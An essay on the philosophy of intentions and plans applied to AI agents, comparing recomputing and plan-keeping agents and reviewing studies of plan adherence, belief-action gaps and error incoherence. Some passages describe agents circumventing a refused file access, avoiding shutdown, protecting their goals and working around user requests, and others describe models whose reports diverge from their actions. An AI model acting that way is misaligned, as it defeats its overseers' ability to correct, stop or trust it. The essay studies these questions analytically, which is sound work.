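Tenenbaum thinks these accounts give intentions too much importance. According to his *minimalism*, an intention about the future creates no rational requirements of its own. All such requirements come from what the agent is already doing or from what she judges she has reason to do. His model case of practical incoherence, adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, is someone who mends a water pipe with one hand while making holes in it with a pickaxe. If two intentions don't threaten to produce a conflict like this, or a conflict between what the agent does and what she thinks she should do, he sees nothing clearly incoherent about having both.

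He tests the view on an example in which he plans a holiday. He judges that he should go away in December and that several cities, including Paris and London, would be equally good. He decides on Paris and buys a non-refundable ticket a few days later. Before the decision, his judgement that he should go somewhere already gave him reason to prepare. After he buys the ticket, its cost can give him a reason to choose Paris. So the intention could create a requirement of its own only between the decision and the purchase, and he is no worse off if he switches to London then. He must still make sure that he goes somewhere, but his original judgement already required that.

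Tenenbaum treats long projects as ordinary actions that take a long time. Someone building a cathedral has to order stone because she is already building, just as someone shopping for bread has to queue at the checkout because she is already shopping. On this view, a builder that recomputes every choice can pursue the cathedral today, reconsider the whole project tomorrow, and still have had good reason to order the stone.

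The view is less convincing when the agent can't compare its options, as the case of Larry showed. A builder who can't compare the value of a cathedral with that of a hospital might switch between them every year and finish neither.

Tenenbaum's argument is about people, so none of this depends on unlimited computing power. He sets aside one possible exception, a requirement to be disposed not to reconsider. The best defence of that requirement is that gathering information and reasoning take people time and effort. The defence would be weaker if deliberation took neither.

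He is also sceptical of appeals to self-governance and to human weakness. Self-governance is one of many things people want, so it may give them a reason to keep a plan, but it doesn't automatically override their other reasons. Someone who knows she is bad at arithmetic may trust a friend's answer over her own, but she doesn't need a special rule for this. She wants the right answer and thinks her friend is more likely to have it. An AI system with evidence that its new calculations are unreliable could trust an earlier one for the same reason.

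### Rationality at a single moment

The philosopher Brian Hedden defends a more general view, *time-slice rationality*, which holds that the rational choice for a person now depends only on her present state of mind. Her past decisions matter only if they affect what she now believes or wants, and her past opinions have no more authority in themselves than another person's. On this view, a recomputing agent isn't irrational for ignoring its earlier choices. A plan-keeping agent can be rational too, if its present beliefs and desires support following the plan.

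Ferrero (2014), in *Diachronic Structural Rationality*, considers a long mathematical proof developed by a series of thinkers who each exist only for a moment. Each thinker receives the earlier results as if remembering them, adds a step and disappears. Each can still understand the whole proof and want somebody to finish it. A long inquiry therefore needs reliable records, but it doesn't need a lasting agent who intends to complete it.

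A practical project also needs shared values. A sound proof is just as useful to a thinker with different priorities, but a decision to build a cathedral gives little guidance to someone who would rather have a hospital. Ferrero points out that even a single person may not meet this condition, because their values can change enormously over a lifetime. An AI system with fixed values might meet it better than most people do, even if it kept no plans.

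Ferrero does find one rational requirement that goes beyond the present moment. People are irrational if they reject what they remember without suspecting that the memory or the original conclusion is faulty, because this cuts them off from their own past. This requirement may not count against an agent that ignores an earlier decision and recomputes. Ferrero is less confident that the requirement applies to intentions than to beliefs, since people may no longer share the values behind an old intention. The agent also keeps its evidence, so it can work out again whatever was worth keeping in the decision.

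Ferrero finds no unconditional requirement to make plans. An agent that cares about being a planner would be incoherent if it didn't form stable plans. For other agents, the case for planning depends on how much they would gain from it over their lives. He thinks this case is very strong for people, but he bases it partly on their being limited agents.

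## Predicting the behaviour of a system that recomputes its choices

An AI system that doesn't need intentions can still act as a persistent agent, even if it stores no decisions. The travel program's goal is the same every second, so its steps keep taking the passenger closer to home.

### Persistence from an unchanging goal

Suppose two programs are each driving a passenger home. The journey takes five hours and crosses a bridge after four. After one hour they reach a fork, and the radio reports that the bridge is closed. The other road from the fork takes five hours. The recomputing program includes the report in its next calculation, takes the other road and arrives after six hours. The plan-keeping program reconsiders only when a step of its plan fails, so it drives to the bridge, returns to the fork and takes the other road, arriving after $4 + 3 + 5 = 12$ hours. With a better trigger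 for reconsidering, such as any traffic report that mentions its route, it would also have arrived after six hours.

The recomputing program may also give up sooner, if a fresh calculation shows that the journey is no longer worth finishing. Until then, if one route is closed, it will take the next best one. The same applies to obstacles people create on purpose. If someone refuses an agent access to a file, and the agent's goal gives no weight to the refusal, it will look for another way to get the contents when it next recalculates.

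Being switched off is also an obstacle. *The Veto Variable* (2026) traces this kind of persistence to the goal itself. If a system must keep running for some time to achieve a goal, an early shutdown sets the goal back, so the system has a reason to avoid it. It can work out this reason again at every step. But agents usually have more than one goal, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that what serves one goal may not serve all of them together. If the travel program gives enough weight to letting its users switch it off, allowing them to do so will serve its goals better overall, even if the passenger gets home late.

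### Five cases

The two kinds of agent should behave differently in some situations even if they have the same goal. Suppose two language-model agents each have to get a passenger home by Sunday night as cheaply as possible, and neither has bought a ticket. The plan-keeping agent has written down a plan to put the passenger on the six o'clock flight, and reconsiders only if a step fails or it sees a chance to save more than $50. The recomputing agent keeps notes on fares but no plan. Both reason accurately, and nobody else is relying on the flight.

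Prediction also depends on where the goal is stored. It may be in the prompt, the text that a user or developer supplies and the model reads at each step. It may be in notes that the agent writes and rereads, or training may have built it into the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to any text.

| What happens | Recomputing agent | Plan-keeping agent | Assumption about the goal |
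|---|---|---|---|
| A train turns out to be $10 cheaper | Takes the train | Stays with the flight | It can be in any of the three places |
| Someone deletes the agent's notes | Carries on, with less information | Makes a new plan, perhaps a different one | It is in the prompt or the weights |
| The airport closes | Changes route as soon as it finds out | Changes route once something triggers reconsideration | It can be in any of the three places |
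| The user decides to stay until Monday | Changes course at the next step | May still book the Sunday flight | It is in the prompt, and the user has updated it |
| Someone asks what it will do tomorrow | Predicts its own choice | Reads out its plan | It will be the same tomorrow |

The agents differ most clearly over the cheaper train. The recomputing agent compares only total costs, so it switches to save $10, while the plan-keeping agent ignores any saving below $50. When the airport closes, they differ only in how soon they respond, as they did at the bridge.

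Deleting the notes makes either agent stop pursuing the goal only if they contain the sole copy of it. If the goal is in the prompt or the weights, the recomputing agent loses only evidence. It can look up the fares again, but it can't recover something a travel agent told it on the phone. The plan-keeping agent also loses its plan and has to make another.

Recomputing has an advantage when instructions change. If the prompt now specifies Monday, the recomputing agent works towards Monday from its next step. A stored plan can outlast the instruction it came from, as promises did for some of the assistants that Wei and colleagues tested. The prediction is different if the goal is in the weights. Suppose training has made a model favour the cheapest journey whatever its users want. Both agents will then treat a request for business class as a circumstance to work around, and will look for ways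 to return to cheaper seats. Many assistants get their goals from both sources, since training disposes them to follow the prompt and the prompt specifies what to do.

If someone asks what each agent will do tomorrow, the plan-keeping agent can usually give the better short answer. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some other option will be at least slightly cheaper by then, and a 3% chance of a change big enough to trigger reconsideration. The answer "the six o'clock flight" is then right 97% of the time for the plan-keeping agent and 80% of the time for the recomputing one. The recomputing agent could give a conditional answer, such as "the flight, unless the train costs less than $150". Either answer is useful only if it comes from the same process that will make the choice.

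### Do agents carry out the plans they declare?

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, from September 2026, tests this on three open models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. The tasks came from four benchmarks, covering household chores in a simulated home, two kinds of web browsing and software repairs. In one condition, the model wrote a plan and then acted one step at a time, with the plan in its input but nothing forcing it to comply. A program then matched each step of the plan to the model's actions. The model kept its plan if every step the program could check happened in the planned order, even with other actions in between.

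| Tasks | DeepSeek | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores (ALFWorld) | 27% | 24% | 22% |
| Web browsing (Mind2Web) | 45% | 36% | 28% |
| Web browsing (WebArena) | 68% | 42% | 61% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 25% | 24% | 12% |

The models kept longer plans less often. For household chores, DeepSeek kept 37% of plans with four or five steps and 21% of those with six or seven. Much of this drop would be expected because longer plans have more steps to miss. If the model had an 80% chance of carrying out each step in order, it would keep about 37% of the shorter plans and 23% of the longer ones. But Gemma's rate fell from 50% to 5%, far more than a constant chance per step would produce.

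These percentages are rough. Two people judged 100 of the household runs, and they agreed only modestly with the program and with each other (between 0.31 and 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Skipping a step can also be sensible. An agent that planned to look for an apple in the fridge and then on the table has no reason to open the fridge if it can already see the apple on the table.

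The written plan also did little for success. DeepSeek completed 44% of the household tasks without a plan and 48% with one in its input, and on software repairs it did slightly worse with a plan, 36% against 38%. The researchers then had ordinary programs enforce the structure of a plan. One of these divided the task into subgoals and handed each to a separate worker, which raised DeepSeek's success to 84% on household tasks and 44% on software repairs. (The study's highest household figure, 92%, comes from a method that carries out several plans and picks the best result, so it partly reflects extra attempts.)

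DeepSeek completed 56% of the household tasks when a program held it to a fixed plan, and 63% when a program revised the rest of the plan after each step. So the improvement doesn't seem to come from refusing to reconsider, and dividing up the work may have mattered more.

An agent's plan is therefore good evidence of what it will attempt if a program hands out the steps in order. The plan is weak evidence when it is only included in the model's input, and the agent's goal and circumstances may then predict its behaviour better. Stronger models may follow their plans more closely than these three did.

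### What an agent reports and what it does

An agent may depart from its plan because it misread its surroundings, or because it read them correctly but still acted badly. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (October 2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They analysed 200 runs in which gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, had to fetch a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a 9 by 9 grid. Before each move, the model was shown the whole grid and told whether it had the key, but it had no record of its earlier moves. It was therefore close to a pure recomputing agent, and the current state contained everything relevant to the task.

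The researchers trained small classifiers to read the agent's position, and whether it had the key and had opened the door, from the model's internal activations. They also inferred from its moves how much it seemed to value each state. They could then calculate how much worse its move was than the best one available, by its own apparent values and beliefs:

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}\left[g(s'_{a'})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[g(s'_a)\right].$$

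Here $a$ is the move the agent made, $s'_a$ is the state it leads to and $g$ is the inferred value of a state. The averages use the probabilities the classifiers gave each possible present state. $R$, the belief-action gap, is zero if no other move looks better.

The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers made the model move without reasoning first and 0.268 after it reasoned, so reasoning brought the model's moves more into line with what it seemed to believe and value. But the classifiers named the exact square in 34.8% of cases before reasoning and only 13.1% afterwards, so the improvement did not seem to come from a more precise picture of the grid.

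The gap is only as reliable as the inferred values, which predicted new moves poorly: 45.2% correctly after reasoning and 29.2% before, when guessing among four directions would get 25% right. The simplest evidence of a gap doesn't depend on these values and comes from three cases that Okcu and colleagues give as illustrations. In each, the model correctly reported in a separate query that a wall blocked a certain direction, and then tried to move that way.

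The researchers also interrupted the model partway through its reasoning to see which move it would make at that point. Its preferred move changed six times per decision on average and typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. When the text also announced a choice, the preference had almost always settled before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens. The changes rarely came from correcting a mistake about the grid. Only 14 of the 682 changes coincided with a change in whether the model's reports about its surroundings were correct.

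Adding a single sentence could change the model's choice of move. When the researchers inserted a claim that the second-choice move was correct, the model always switched to it if the probability of the move it originally chose had been below 70% at that point. Even when that probability was 95% or more, the model switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

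An agent can describe its surroundings correctly and still make a poor move, and it may announce a choice long after settling on it. Interrupting its reasoning predicts the current move better, but not later ones, because the agent in this study starts again at each move. To predict what it will do tomorrow, it would be better to put it in the expected situation many times and count its choices than to ask for its plans. The study covers one small model in one simple world, so the size of the gap between what stronger agents say and what they do is unknown.

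### Would a rational agent protect its goal?

Persistence also depends on whether the goal stays the same. According to the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro popularized, agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. Protecting the final goal from change is supposed to be one of these, because an agent whose goal changes is less likely to achieve the original one.

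In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to protect its goal. They distinguish *means-rationality* (taking suitable means to one's ends) from *ends-rationality* (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The instrumental convergence thesis concerns only means-rationality, since it is supposed to hold whatever the agent's ends are.

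Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and wakes up with no interest in the wall. She took means to her goal on the first day and took none on the second, when she no longer had the goal. Southan and his co-authors argue that an agent who drops a goal this way never fails to take a required means to a goal it has.

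Southan and colleagues argue that means-rationality allows an agent to set itself up to fail at a goal, as long as it will no longer have the goal when the failure occurs. This is their reply to the objection that Marian went wrong when she decided not to press the button, since she still wanted the wall to be blue and knew that it wouldn't be unless she pressed it.

The most direct responses to this came in an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, which Southan joined. One critic argues that people are means-irrational if they don't take the necessary means to their ends, whether or not they later count as having failed. The critic concludes that Marian was irrational when she didn't press the button, because pressing it was necessary for something she wanted at the time.

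This seems right if her goal is for the wall to be blue. It would be wrong if her goal were only to satisfy whatever goals she happens to have. Other participants express the difference with two ways of scoring the future:

$$\sum_t V_0(s_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_t V_t(s_t).$$

Here $V_0$ is the agent's present goal, $V_t$ is the goal it will have at time $t$, and $s_t$ is the state of the world at that time. Suppose an agent whose goal is to make paperclips will make 10 a day for ten days, but could change its goal tonight and make 10 cakes a day from tomorrow. By its present goal, keeping the goal is worth 100 and changing it is worth only 10. If the agent instead values each day's output by that day's goal, both options are worth 100, so it has no reason to resist the change. It would even have a reason to adopt a goal that is easier to satisfy.

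Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and that AI systems might protect their goals for other reasons. He claims only that dropping a goal isn't irrational, which he says doesn't predict what an agent will do. *The Veto Variable* reports that another philosopher, Gallow, also finds the convergence thesis weaker than its supporters suggest. In his analysis, desires chosen at random only bias an agent towards certain choices, but one of those biases is towards preserving its desires.

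None of this depends on whether the agent keeps plans. A recomputing agent that scores the whole future by its present goal would press Marian's button because that is the best next step. It may have a reason to stop the user from changing the prompt if its goal is to get the passenger home on Sunday, but a new prompt doesn't threaten the goal of doing whatever the current prompt asks. Once its goal has changed, though, a recomputing agent immediately stops working for the old one, while a plan-keeping agent might go on painting the wall for a while because the plan was still in its notes.

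### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An unchanging goal doesn't produce persistent behaviour if the agent applies it erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is systematic and how much is inconsistent. They usually gave a model each task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

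Bias is the distance between the average result and the target, and variance measures how much the results differ between attempts. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10 and a model answers 12 half the time and 16 half the time. The average is 14, so the squared bias is 16, the variance is 4, and the error-incoherence is 4 out of 20, or 20%. If it answered 6 and 14 equally often, the average would be right and the error-incoherence would be 100%.

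Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025, and the open Qwen3 models on tasks that included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. When the researchers divided attempts at the same question into a longer and a shorter half, the longer half was more incoherent, though about equally accurate, so the pattern wasn't only due to hard questions taking longer.

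Larger models were not consistently more coherent. In the Qwen3 family, they were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their error-incoherence stayed about the same or rose, though this trend was noisy. Averaging answers from several attempts reduced variance, which was inversely proportional to the number of attempts. An agent acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo its actions and try again.

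Hägele and colleagues expect that advanced AI systems working on complex tasks will cause unpredictable accidents more often than they will consistently pursue a wrong goal. But most of the tasks they tested had clear right answers, and they believe the models' training objectives were not seriously wrong for those tasks. The tests were therefore unlikely to reveal a wrong goal. The researchers worry that if the training objective is wrong, bias (consistent error) will dominate as models become more capable.

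A wrong goal should produce systematic errors in both kinds of agent. The recomputing agent would apply it again at every step, even after someone had corrected the previous step. Random errors of judgement should affect the two kinds of agent differently, though perhaps not in the way one would expect. Suppose an agent has to walk straight ahead for ten steps. Each judgement of direction contains an error that moves the agent an average of 1 metre to the right per step, with a variance of 1, and the agent doesn't notice the drift. Both kinds of agent end up 10 metres off course on average, so their squared bias is 100.

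The recomputing agent makes ten independent errors, which partly cancel out, so the variance of its final position is 10. The plan-keeping agent judges the direction once and repeats the same error ten times, so its variance is $10^2 = 100$. Its error-incoherence is 50% (100/200), compared with 9% (10/110) for the recomputing agent. The plan-keeping agent looks more consistent within a single walk because it goes in a straight line, but the measure compares separate walks, and its final position varies more between them.

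The recomputing agent would lose this advantage if it made the same error every time, or if changing course set it back, as it did the agents that wavered between goals. So high error-incoherence isn't enough to tell whether an agent keeps plans. One would also have to look at how its errors are related within each run.

### Intentions without a stored plan

Whether a recomputing agent has intentions depends on whether an intention has to be a stored state. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention by the reasons for an action. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it were also guaranteed to cause that outcome. For example, someone who waters her plants, but wouldn't bother if they were sure to grow anyway, intends them to grow.

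Suppose the travel program buys a $200 ticket for a passenger who values getting home at $300. Buying is worth $100 and doing nothing is worth zero. If doing nothing were also certain to get the passenger home, it would be worth $300 and the program would not buy the ticket, so the program intended to get the passenger home. The ticket also earns air miles, which the program does not value. If doing nothing were certain to earn the miles too, it would still be worth zero and the program would still buy the ticket, so it did not intend to earn them.

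When an agent's values are unknown, Ward and colleagues propose to test whether it intends an outcome by guaranteeing that outcome and seeing whether the agent changes its behaviour. They apply this test to CoinRun, a video game where the aim is to collect a coin. An agent that had trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level ignored a coin placed directly in front of it and carried on to the end, so it hadn't intended to get the coin. An agent that had trained with coins in various places did change course, which by this test means it had intended to get the coin.

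The test can mislead when the change affects more than the outcome. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach the user. More likely, it refused because the added sentence made the request look more dangerous.

Ward and colleagues distinguish their notion from intentions for the future, and it doesn't require a stored plan. In another of their examples, a robot told to fetch coffee resists attempts to switch it off before it has done so. Staying switched on is one of the outcomes it intends, even if it works out afresh each time that it needs to resist. So the travel program can have intentions in their sense without having any in Bratman's. Predicting whether the program will look for another route requires knowing what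 it intends in Ward's sense, but someone meeting the six o'clock flight needs to know whether it will keep its plan, or how it will choose when the time comes.

Ward's test works best on agents that behave coherently. Shea (2026) argues in *Representation and Agency* that behaviour-based accounts of agency already include some coherence, because they attribute goals from patterns in behaviour. Accounts based on a system's internal representations have to add coherence as a separate condition. A system may represent several goals and calculate well at each moment how to achieve them, yet keep undoing its previous action. Shea thinks agents therefore need mechanisms for unity of purpose, and need them more as their machinery for pursuing goals becomes more complex.

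Suppose the travel program switches to a slower train that saves $50 and takes three hours longer. An hour later it gives more weight to time and pays $80 to switch back. The passenger will arrive at the original time but $30 poorer. A stored plan could have prevented this, and so could a fixed exchange rate between money and time. A language model that takes its goals from its prompt, its notes and its training, and weighs them differently each time, may have neither. It might then fail to stick to any course of action, however quickly it could deliberate.
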